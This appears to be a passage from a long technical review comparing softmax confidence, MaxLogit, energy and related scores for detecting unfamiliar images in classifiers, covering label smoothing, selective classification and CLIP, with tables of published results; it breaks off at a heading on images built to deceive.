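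LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector only during training, so its results don't rule out length as useful for detection. After training, MSP uses the ordinary logits, whose lengths can vary. On the CIFAR-10 network, most unfamiliar images then had a top probability of around 0.1, which means that their ten logits were nearly equal. If their logit vectors were also short, length would still help distinguish them from familiar images. The experiment does show that an ordinary loss can make length less informative by encouraging it to grow.

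Later work also treats the norm's usefulness as something training can change. *GEODE* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, the feature norms of CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images overlapped, with a gap of 0.32 between the groups, and that its own training method widened the gap to 1.04. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalise the feature vectors instead of the logits and argue that this frees the feature norms from the constraints of neural collapse. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-Based SoftMax Loss* (Noh and colleagues, 2023) trains on angles and then combines the feature norm with a Mahalanobis distance. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem in LogitNorm that limits how much normalising the logits helps some detectors.

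### Why softmax confidence works at all

Pearce and colleagues use both feature length and angle to explain the moderate success of MSP. They describe a deep network as a filter for the features that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar images usually contain fewer of those features, or contain them in unusual combinations. In their ResNet-18s, both the feature norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for unfamiliar images.

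Their second explanation is the arrangement of the output weights. Trained networks tend to spread their weight vectors almost evenly, apart from weak correlations between related classes such as dog breeds. To test whether this matters, they trained a small network on three digits with its output weights frozen in various arrangements and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. All versions classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spaced or freely trained weights detected the clothing well. Evenly spaced weights make every pair of classes equally similar, so good detection doesn't require some classes to be more alike than others, at least in this easy test.

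They summarise both explanations in a simplified formula. For evenly spaced weight vectors of length 1,

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (cos θ_max + 1/(K − 1))))

where θ_max is the angle to the best-matching class. With many classes, 1/(K − 1) is close to zero, and MSP then ranks images almost exactly by ‖h‖ cos θ_max, which is also what MaxLogit measures. If the two scores rank images differently in practice, the cause must be something the formula leaves out. The formula assumes that the other classes all match equally badly, so it has no place for a "malamute" logit that is nearly as high as "husky".

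Pearce and colleagues also measured what causes softmax confidence to fail. They trained ResNet-18s on each of five small datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar images. A score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. Estimating how common each feature vector was among the training images raised this to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to softmax being confident far from the training features and unconfident on ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same features.

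Overlap matters because images with identical features also have identical logits, so no score computed from either can separate them. However, the 7.4 points attributed to overlap also include any error in the density estimate, so its true share could be smaller. The split also varied by dataset. For CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for 17.5 points and softmax for 2.0, but for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, overlap accounted for 1.5 and softmax for 9.7.

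Better features can remove much of the overlap. The density score reached almost 100% with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. But this test used five very different collections, including satellite images, pets and flowers, and Pearce and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to other kinds of unfamiliar image.

### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different measurements. Vaze and colleagues show that the average feature norm is lower for unknown classes, and Zhang and Xiang find the same on CIFAR-100. But averages can differ even when the norms of known and unknown classes overlap so much that the norm is a poor detector, as Zhang and Xiang's AUROC of 56.9% shows.

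The experiments also differ in ways that could change the result. Vaze and colleagues used six known classes, no bias terms, and unknown classes from the same dataset. Zhang and Xiang used 100 known classes and unfamiliar images from other datasets, which also differ in texture and framing. Since changing only the loss and the final layer raised MaxNorm from 43.9% to 89.9%, neither result is likely to hold for classifiers in general.

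A fairer comparison would use the same trained network and test images throughout and change one property of the scores at a time. Begon and Geurts in effect made this comparison for the offset common to all logits. Their high-temperature softmax score ignores the offset, and it did about as well as the raw largest logit on CIFAR-10.

Rescaling every feature vector to the same length would remove the feature norm. Zhang and Xiang did this for MaxLogit, and Nguyen and colleagues removed the norm together with the biases and weight lengths. Explaining MaxLogit's advantage over MSP would also require computing MSP from the rescaled features, which neither paper reports. The norm would explain the advantage if it disappeared after rescaling, while competition between similar classes would be a more likely cause if it remained.

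Whether it matters which classes respond together has to be tested separately, with the shuffling test suggested earlier for OpenMax. None of these papers ran that test. MaxLogit and MSP ignore which class each losing logit belongs to, so their success can't be evidence that a detector benefits from knowing which classes resemble each other.

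## How much logits gain over softmax in comparative tests

A network computes its softmax probabilities from its logits, so researchers can compare MaxLogit and MSP on the same network and images. Any difference in AUROC then comes from the score alone. Many published gains come from comparisons that also change the network, so they overstate what the logits contribute.

### Better training and a better score

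Vaze and colleagues report that their improved baseline, which uses MaxLogit, beat the published results for MSP by an average of 15.6 points of AUROC on six open-set benchmarks. They also trained their networks better, but they give MSP results for those networks too, so readers can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the training.

In four of the benchmarks, the network learns some classes of a dataset and has to reject the rest. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it learns four CIFAR-10 classes and has to reject 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

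| Benchmark | Known classes | MSP, earlier training | MSP, better training | MaxLogit, better training | Gain from training | Gain from MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| House numbers | 6 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
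| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 25.0 | 0.3 |

Across the six benchmarks, training adds an average of 13.9 points and MaxLogit adds 1.7, so training accounts for almost nine tenths of the combined improvement.

The earlier MSP results were low largely because they came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600, with stronger random alterations of the training images and a better learning-rate schedule. Even their simplest Tiny ImageNet network, trained for 100 epochs, reached 68.9% with MSP, 11 points above the earlier figure.

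A gain of 1.7 points can still be useful when AUROC is already high. On CIFAR+10, MaxLogit cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 4.4 points to 2.1. On Tiny ImageNet, the shortfall only fell from 17.3 points to 17.0, but this small gain may not be typical because the Tiny ImageNet network was the only one of the six trained with label smoothing.

All these results are averages over five choices of known classes. In a related experiment with MSP, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points across these choices. Comparing both scores on the same classes removes some of this variation, but Vaze and colleagues don't report how much the difference between the scores varies.

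Better training also brings plain MSP close to the published result for ARPL+CS, a more elaborate method that trains on artificially generated confusing examples. MSP averages 92.8% on the six benchmarks, compared with 93.0% for ARPL+CS. When ARPL+CS gets better training too, it averages 94.5%, against 94.6% for MaxLogit.

The same paper also compares MaxLogit's results on strong CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks (95.1% and 80.8%) with published MSP results (90.9% and 75.5%). The gaps of 4.2 and 5.3 points are easy to misread as the effect of the score alone, but they again reflect both a different network and a different score.

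### Gains from mislabelled images

AUROC counts accepting a familiar image as correct even if the classifier then labels it wrongly. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) instead plots the share of familiar images that are both accepted and correctly labeled against the share of unfamiliar images that are accepted, as the acceptance threshold changes.

On the simplest Tiny ImageNet network, MaxLogit had a slightly higher AUROC than MSP but a lower OSCR (50.7% against 51.4%). *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) objects that papers often give OSCR as a single number without saying how they computed it, and assumes that the number is the area under the curve.

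On that assumption, OSCR equals the classifier's accuracy multiplied by the AUROC for correctly labelled images alone. The network's accuracy was 64.3%, so MSP's AUROC on those images is 51.4 / 64.3, or about 80%. The rest of the overall AUROC must come from the mislabelled images, which gives (68.9 − 51.4) / 35.7, or about 49%. The same calculation for MaxLogit completes the table. (The figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over five choices of classes.)

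| Familiar images | Share | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 64.3% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Mislabelled | 35.7% | 49.0% | 52.9% |
| All | 100% | 68.9% | 69.6% |

MaxLogit's advantage on this network comes entirely from images that the network mislabels. For images it labels correctly, MSP separates familiar from unfamiliar slightly better. This fits the argument that similar classes lower the largest probability by splitting it between them, because an image that resembles two known classes is both easy to mislabel and likely to get a low MSP. But an operator who wants to reject wrong labels as well as unfamiliar objects would benefit little from accepting more of these images.

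### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Small benchmarks also leave it unclear what should count as a new class. Vaze and colleagues describe a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthairs that then sees a poodle. The poodle is new if the classes are breeds, but not if they are dogs and cats. With only two training classes, there is no way to tell which is meant.

Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore adds three datasets, one each for types of bird, car and aircraft. Training a network to classify 100 bird species establishes species as the relevant distinction. The benchmark also includes the close and distant ImageNet classes described earlier.

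The unknown classes are grouped as easy or hard by how closely each one resembles its nearest known class. For birds, similarity is calculated from 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species has a list of how often each attribute appears in its photographs, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how alike the species are. Vaze and colleagues sampled a million ways of choosing the 100 known species and kept the one that made the unknown species hardest to reject.

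For aircraft, an easy unknown class comes from a manufacturer absent from training. Harder ones share a manufacturer with a known class, and the hardest also share a family, as the A330-200 does with the A330-300. Vaze and colleagues group the cars by make, model, body type and year. They consider this the least reliable grouping, because cars with similar names don't always look alike.

MaxLogit's AUROC was lower on hard unfamiliar classes than on easy ones, falling from 88.3% to 79.3% for birds, from 90.7% to 82.3% for aircraft, and from 78.7% to 72.8% for ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues compare MaxLogit only with ARPL on this benchmark, so these results can't show how much it gains over MSP. A classifier for 100 similar bird species would be a particularly good test of that gain, since MSP should perform worst when all the known classes look alike.

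### Large evaluations from 2024

In the tests across both fields described earlier, Wang, Vaze and Han also found that scores that respond to feature magnitude, such as MaxLogit, were consistently promising at scale. Vaze also worked on the study that recommended MaxLogit, so the two studies are not fully independent. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding softmax, because MSP responds to feature magnitude too.

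Bisgin and colleagues tested five methods, including MSP, MaxLogit and OpenMax, on ResNet-50s trained on parts of ImageNet. In the first set-up, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes are very different from dogs. In the third, the known and unknown classes come from the same broader groups and are harder to tell apart.

Each network was trained in three ways. The first used only the known classes. The second added an output for "other" and trained it on extra classes. The third trained the network to assign each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K when shown inputs from those extra classes. This approach improved nearly all the detection methods, and OpenMax was among those that benefited most from better-trained networks. But most methods did poorly on classes absent from training, especially in the harder set-ups.

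OpenMax's result there provides no direct evidence about logits, because Bisgin and colleagues apply its distance measure to feature vectors instead.

On the six small benchmarks, the published OpenMax results that Vaze and colleagues collected average 79.3%, compared with 79.0% for MSP with the earlier training. OpenMax ranges from 1.8 points better than MSP on CIFAR-10 to 0.9 points worse on CIFAR+50. Comparing patterns of logits, as OpenMax does, brought almost no benefit on average, although those networks may have been too poorly trained to test it fairly.

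### Recent rankings by type of test

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about 20 scores on two kinds of network. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. They trained both on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, and the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

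They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups using CLIP, which represents each image as a vector. One of their four measures was the average distance from an image to the closest class average. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, this distance was 0.63 for its own test images, 0.81 for CIFAR-100 and 1.06 for textures, so CIFAR-100 counted as near and textures as far. These labels apply to whole datasets, so a near dataset can still contain many classes that don't resemble any known class.

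Instead of AUROC, they used two measures based on the mistakes a system makes as it accepts more images. Suppose a system accepts 50 of 100 images and gets five of those wrong. AURC counts the five as a share of the accepted images (10%), and AUGRC as a share of all images (5%). Both average over all thresholds, and lower is better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then ranked the scores and used statistical tests to find the leading group in each setting. The most consistent members of these groups were:

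| Images to reject | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled familiar images | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
| Near unfamiliar datasets | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Middle and far unfamiliar datasets | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

For mislabelled images, scores based on softmax probabilities perform best on both networks. In a worked example with six scores on CIFAR-10, MSP had the third-best average rank and energy had the worst. Logit scores are among the best only for near datasets on VGG-13. The tests on unfamiliar datasets excluded mislabelled images, so those images can't explain that result.

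The ranking may understate the difference between MaxLogit and ordinary MSP, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned a softmax temperature on validation images before computing the scores. The temperature divides all logits by the same number, which doesn't change how MaxLogit ranks images but can improve MSP, as it did for the Swin network in *GEN*.

Most of the scores that lead elsewhere add information from the feature vector:

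- NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of how closely the features match those of confidently classified training images.
- CTM is the cosine score of Nguyen and colleagues.
- Kernel PCA learns a curved surface on which familiar features lie and measures how far a new image falls from it.
- fDBD averages the distances from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class, then divides by the distance from the features to their overall training average.
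- GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by how far the softmax probabilities are from an even spread.

Neither fDBD nor GradNorm uses the common offset that softmax removes from the logits. GradNorm uses the softmax probabilities directly, and fDBD uses differences between logits, in which the offset cancels. They do better than MaxLogit in some settings because they also use the features.

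Only the transformer had been pre-trained, so comparing the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Its pre-training data may also have included some of the supposedly unknown classes, a possibility Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say they did not fully check.

Results also vary between training datasets in OpenOOD, the shared benchmark that Zhang and colleagues extended. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that in OpenOOD's first release, the best methods for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were different, and some ImageNet tests were easier than the CIFAR ones. More classes therefore don't always make detection harder.

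### Paired differences between MaxLogit and MSP

The next table lists paired AUROCs, in per cent, from the studies discussed so far, ordered by number of known classes. It includes the energy score where the same study reports it. Each row compares scores on one network, or on networks trained the same way. The studies use different unfamiliar images, so the differences in the last column are more comparable across studies than the AUROCs are.

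| Study | Known classes | Network | Unfamiliar images | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | MaxLogit minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues | 4 | Small convolutional | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 94.0 | 96.5 | – | +2.5 |
| Vaze and colleagues | 6 | Small convolutional | Other CIFAR-10 classes | 90.1 | 93.6 | – | +3.5 |
| Liang and colleagues (LogitGap) | 10 | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Several datasets | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 | +0.1 |
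| Vaze and colleagues | 20 | Small convolutional | Other Tiny ImageNet classes | 82.7 | 83.0 | – | +0.3 |
| Zhang and Xiang | 100 | Wide ResNet (convolutional) | Six datasets | 76.2 | 81.0 | – | +4.8 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 365 | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Textures | 65 | 79 | – | +14 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 365 | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | New kinds of scene | 61 | 64 | – | +3 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 1,000 | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Textures and scenes | 78.0 | 82.3 | – | +4.3 |
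| *GEN* | 1,000 | BiT (convolutional) | Four datasets | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.4 | +1.4 |
| *GEN* | 1,000 | RepVGG (convolutional) | Four datasets | 78.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 | −0.5 |
| *GEN* | 1,000 | ResNet-50-D (convolutional) | Four datasets | 78.0 | 75.5 | 71.3 | −2.5 |
| *GEN* | 1,000 | DeiT (transformer) | Four datasets | 79.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 | −2.6 |
| *GEN* | 1,000 | Swin (transformer) | Four datasets | 87.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | +0.8 |
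| *GEN* | 1,000 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Four datasets | 89.3 | 94.6 | 94.9 | +5.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,000 | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | Five datasets | 80.3 | 73.8 | 57.6 | −6.5 |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | 1,000 | MAE-H (transformer) | Distant ImageNet classes | 80 | 75 | – | −5 |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | 1,000 | MAE-H (transformer) | Close ImageNet classes | 75 | 71 | – | −4 |

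MaxLogit outperforms softmax in every comparison with up to 365 known classes, though sometimes only narrowly. With 1,000 classes, its gain over softmax ranges from −6.5 to +5.3 points. Convolutional networks and transformers both show gains and losses, so architecture type alone doesn't predict which score will do better.

Energy does worse than MaxLogit in every row where energy is reported and MaxLogit does worse than MSP. We would expect this because energy adds more to an input's score when its softmax confidence is low.

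### The number of similar classes

If MSP fails because known classes are similar to each other, MaxLogit's advantage should grow as a classifier learns more similar classes. Some results for small images are consistent with this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, energy beat MSP by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. The table shows a similar contrast for MaxLogit, which gained 0.1 points over MSP for a CIFAR-10 network and 4.8 for a CIFAR-100 network, though these figures come from different studies.

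The pattern doesn't continue to 1,000 classes. *GEN* tests six networks on the same ImageNet classes and the same unfamiliar images, yet MaxLogit's advantage over MSP varies by almost eight points. The classes are equally similar in all six tests, so the variation must come from the networks. Zhang and Xiang also found a change on CIFAR-100 while keeping the classes and architecture the same. When they replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, MaxLogit went from 4.8 points ahead of MSP to 1.9 points behind.

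CLIP scores images against class names, so the number of classes can change without retraining. In the LogitGap tests, MaxLogit trailed MSP by 0.2 points with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and by 0.3 points with 100. But CLIP's logits may behave differently from those of an ordinary classifier.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained networks on both the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and its 20 superclasses, which allows the more direct test suggested earlier. On VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit were among the best scores for the 20 superclasses but became less dominant as the number of classes grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the similarity argument. However, they ranked MaxLogit against all the other scores, so it could have fallen behind fDBD and still widened its lead over MSP. They don't report the difference between MaxLogit and MSP, which would settle the question for these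 networks.

### When the unknown class resembles a known one

MaxLogit ignores the second-highest logit, which can be a weakness when an unfamiliar image resembles several known classes. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a "husky" logit of 12 and logits of 0 for the other 999 classes. A sled dog of an unknown breed has logits of 13 for both "husky" and "malamute" and 0 for the rest. MSP is 0.99 for the husky and 0.50 for the unknown dog, so it ranks them correctly. MaxLogit ranks them incorrectly because it scores the husky 12 and the unknown dog 13.

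How often this happens depends on how much lower the largest logit usually is for unknown inputs that resemble known ones than for the known inputs themselves. In the table, MaxLogit's advantage on the Places365 network is much smaller for new kinds of scene, which resemble the known ones, than for textures. On MAE-H, MSP outperforms MaxLogit by similar margins on close and distant ImageNet classes.

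The small CIFAR-10 networks of Vaze and colleagues show no such decline. The gain was 3.5 points when the unknown classes came from CIFAR-10 itself, compared with 2.3 and 2.5 points in the two tests that took them from CIFAR-100, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50. Classes from the same dataset share a style of photograph, so low-level differences between datasets can't explain the larger gain. But the networks for the two CIFAR-100 tests learned different sets of known classes and had less room to improve.

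In the LogitGap test of CLIP on deliberately chosen look-alikes, MaxLogit was only 0.1 points ahead of MSP.

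## Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

MaxLogit ignores how close the other logits come to the largest one. That helps when a husky also looks like a malamute and the detector only has to decide whether the picture shows a known class. In some other tasks, a detector should look for a second-largest logit that is close to the largest. How a network is trained can also change what its largest logit measures.

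### Mistakes on familiar images

A photograph with equally high "husky" and "malamute" logits has an MSP of about 0.50, as in the earlier example. If the probabilities are accurate, such photographs are mislabeled about half the time. The low MSP is therefore a correct warning for an operator who wants to reject wrong labels, although it is a false alarm for one who wants to reject unknown objects.

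Selective classification means rejecting predictions that are likely to be wrong. Xia, Laurent and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) that MSP would be the best possible score for this if the softmax probabilities were the true ones. The chance of a wrong label would then be exactly 1 − MSP, so rejecting the images with the lowest MSP would always remove the predictions most likely to be wrong. In practice, softmax probabilities only approximate the true ones, but MaxLogit wouldn't measure the chance of a mistake even in the ideal case, because the largest logit can have the same value whether or not other logits are close to it.

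Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the two scores on images that the network mislabels and on unfamiliar images. The table shows AURC (the average error rate among accepted images) for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The last three rows count every unfamiliar image as an error and exclude familiar images that the network mislabels.

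| Test images | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, MaxLogit | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary familiar images | 7.0% | 8.8% | 0.56% | 0.64% |
| Familiar images with blur, noise or other damage | 28.9% | 31.2% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Familiar images and the other CIFAR dataset | 31.2% | 31.8% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Familiar images and house numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
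| Familiar images and Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% | 19.8% | 19.1% |

MSP does better in the first two rows, where every error is a wrong label on a known class. MaxLogit's average error rate on ordinary images is a quarter higher than MSP's for CIFAR-100 and about a seventh higher for CIFAR-10. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the gap was wider, at 1.4% for MSP and 2.4% for MaxLogit. MaxLogit does better in four of the six comparisons with unfamiliar images, but the gain is large only for CIFAR-100 on Tiny ImageNet.

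MaxLogit can also do worse than MSP when the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes. Jaeger and colleagues trained a convolutional network to identify animals in camera-trap photographs, leaving 40% of the classes out of training. On a test that included those classes, MSP had an AURC of 21.7% and MaxLogit 24.0% (lower is better).

The logit and softmax scores tied at 1.0% for a convolutional network trained to find tumours in tissue images, as the algebra predicts for a task with only two classes.

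Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can change which score performs better. In single precision, 82% of a vision transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1. Switching to double precision raised MSP's AUROC for separating correct labels from wrong ones from 85.9% to 94.9%. On BREEDS, a dataset that regroups ImageNet photographs into broad classes, the transformer's AURC with MSP was 0.46% in single precision and 0.19% in double precision. Lower is better, so MaxLogit's AURC of 0.35% was better than MSP's only in single precision. Some published gains for MaxLogit on transformers may therefore come from rounding, if the researchers computed softmax in single precision.

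Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested beat softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. They argue that most people who deploy a classifier want to catch wrong answers whatever the cause, and that testing only on unfamiliar images misses much of this task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's later ranking is consistent with this result, with MSP and GEN leading for mislabelled images. Xia and colleagues also report that scores designed for unfamiliar inputs do poorly at catching mistakes.

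### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the training target, tends to erase the pattern of similarities between classes. Xia and colleagues show that it also changes the largest logit, and that the change depends on whether the prediction is right.

The derivative of the ordinary training loss with respect to logit k is p_k − t_k, where the target t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Smoothing replaces t_k with (1 − α)t_k + α/K, where α is the smoothing factor and K the number of classes. This adds

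α(t_k − 1/K)

to the derivative. Suppose α is 0.1 and there are 1,000 classes. If the class with the largest logit is correct, smoothing adds 0.0999, and gradient descent pushes that logit down. If the class is wrong, smoothing adds −0.0001, which has almost no effect. For a group of similar images, the average push is proportional to the share of correct predictions, apart from the small α/K term. Smoothing therefore lowers the largest logit most where the network is most reliable.

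Xia and colleagues checked this on new images with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Among predictions with the same MSP, the wrong ones had a higher MaxLogit than the right ones in the smoothed network, while the two groups looked much alike in the ordinary network. So at a given MSP, a high MaxLogit in a smoothed network is a sign of a mistake, but it makes a detector that uses MaxLogit more likely to accept the image.

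Smoothing also degrades MSP. In one test, Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP (9,088 images).

| Smoothing α | Wrong labels on accepted photographs | Wrong labels on accepted sketches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 168 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 470 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 774 |
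| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 905 |

The smoothed networks made fewer mistakes overall, but they assigned higher confidence to the mistakes they made. If an operator could tolerate errors on only 1% of accepted ImageNet photographs, the smoothed networks would have to reject almost all of the photographs.

A correction proposed by Cattelan and Silva largely repairs the damage. It subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit and divides the largest result by the length of the whole vector:

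score = (z_max − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p

The number p sets how length is measured, and a search on validation images chooses it. Unlike LogitNorm, this method leaves training alone.

For example, take p = 2, the ordinary length, and two images with four classes each. The first has logits of 6, 6, −6 and −6, and the second has 0.82, −0.27, −0.27 and −0.27. Both have an MSP of 0.50. MaxLogit is much higher for the first image (6 against 0.82), but the corrected score is higher for the second (0.87 against 0.50). This reversal is useful in a network trained with smoothing, where a higher maximum logit is a worse sign at equal MSP. Xia and colleagues found little benefit in networks trained without smoothing, because the largest logit added little information about mistakes beyond MSP.

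The correction works on logits, but it doesn't need anything that softmax removes, because subtracting the average cancels the common offset.

Vaze and colleagues nevertheless used label smoothing in one of their strong baselines, the Tiny ImageNet network. This is consistent with the results for selective classification, because in a test of unfamiliar-input detection, high confidence on a familiar image improves the score even when the label is wrong. Smoothing would lower the score if it also made the network too confident about unknown objects. Xia and colleagues recommend studying how smoothing affects other kinds of rejection.

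Smoothing may be the reason MaxLogit beat MSP by only 0.3 points on that network, since it encourages all the wrong logits to be equal. If the largest logit leads each of the others by the same amount g, and the logits add up to zero, then

MaxLogit = g(K − 1)/K and MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−g))

Both scores rise with g, so they rank images identically. Unfamiliar images may still have uneven logits. Testing a single network isn't enough to confirm the explanation.

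Smoothing could also account for some of the disagreement between tests on ImageNet. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it. The standard training recipes for DeiT and ConvNeXt, on which MaxLogit trailed MSP, include it, but so does the recipe for Swin, on which MaxLogit was slightly ahead. Training the same network with and without smoothing and comparing both scores on unfamiliar images would show whether smoothing contributes to the disagreement.

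### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained both on captioned images so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a husky". The logit for each class is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and that text's vector, usually multiplied by a constant.

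CLIP's logits differ from those of an ordinary classifier in two ways. They use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the image vector, so a short feature vector can't cause a low logit. Their average can also vary between images, because it measures how well an image matches the average of the label texts, and CLIP's training doesn't force this to be zero. Softmax removes this average, which could improve or hurt detection.

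In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), Ming and colleagues argue that it improves. They observe that an image's similarities to the different labels are nearly uniform, and that softmax sharpens them and separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. They call this the opposite of what happens in classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the largest softmax probability computed from the similarities s_k at a temperature τ:

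MCM = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

Softmax can improve detection only because its denominator includes the other labels. Sharpening alone couldn't, since stretching a score doesn't change how the images rank. An invented example with 1,000 labels shows how the other labels help and why the temperature matters.

| Image | Best label | Second label | Each other label | MCM, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 |
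|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (familiar) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.001105 |
| Unknown object A | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.001094 |
| Unknown object B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.001094 |

Object B has the same similarities as object A plus 0.02 for every label, perhaps because the photograph is clearer. The largest similarity alone wrongly ranks B above the husky. At τ = 0.01, softmax cancels the 0.02 but lowers the husky's score because the husky also resembles a malamute, so both unknown objects rank above it. At τ = 1, the ranking is correct. Cosine similarities differ so little that a temperature of 1 is high for them. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how far the best label's similarity is above the average, which is the high-temperature behaviour that Begon and Geurts found in ordinary classifiers.

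In practice, the best temperature depends on the dataset, according to *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025). The paper still uses MCM as the standard score for the methods it compares, because MCM is simple and needs no retraining.

*Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) provides strong evidence that softmax can help. Using softmax raised its method's average AUROC on four sets of unfamiliar images from 85.4% to 93.1% and lowered FPR95 from 63.8% to 32.8%. But these figures are for a modified version of MCM, and a direct comparison of MCM with MaxLogit gives a much less decisive result.

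Liang and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, when they introduced LogitGap. MCM and MaxLogit had nearly equal AUROCs on CLIP, and FPR95 favoured neither consistently:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | MCM | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | Three datasets | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Three datasets | 49.9% | 46.7% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 20 similar classes | 6.4% | 8.4% |
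| 20 ImageNet classes | 10 similar classes | 22.6% | 20.2% |

Liang and colleagues agree that softmax reduces the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar scores. LogitGap, which like softmax ignores the offset common to all logits, beat both alternatives in all four tests. Liang and colleagues also found that the average logit is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, which suggests that the offset contributes little to separating them. Their results support comparing the best label with the others, but cast doubt on whether softmax gives the others the right weight.

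Fine-tuning can make raw similarities more useful relative to softmax scores. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) reports that, after fine-tuning, the largest similarity before softmax detects unfamiliar images well, especially when the known classes are finely divided. This fits the example above, because finely divided classes produce many close runners-up, which lower the softmax score of familiar images when the temperature is low.

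The choice between logits and softmax scores matters less if the label list also includes things outside the known classes. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a dog detector that mistakes a butterfly for a papillon, a breed with butterfly-shaped ears. Adding the label "butterfly" gives the picture a better match and lowers its probability of being a dog.

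They compared the highest softmax probability among the dog labels with a raw score, the best non-dog similarity minus the best dog similarity. If P is that probability and D is the raw score, then

−log P = D + log(1 + r)

where r depends on the remaining labels. The two scores measure nearly the same thing when r varies little, and neither depends on the common offset. Competition between labels is helpful here because the strongest rival of a dog label is often a correct description of something that isn't a dog.

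### Images built to deceive

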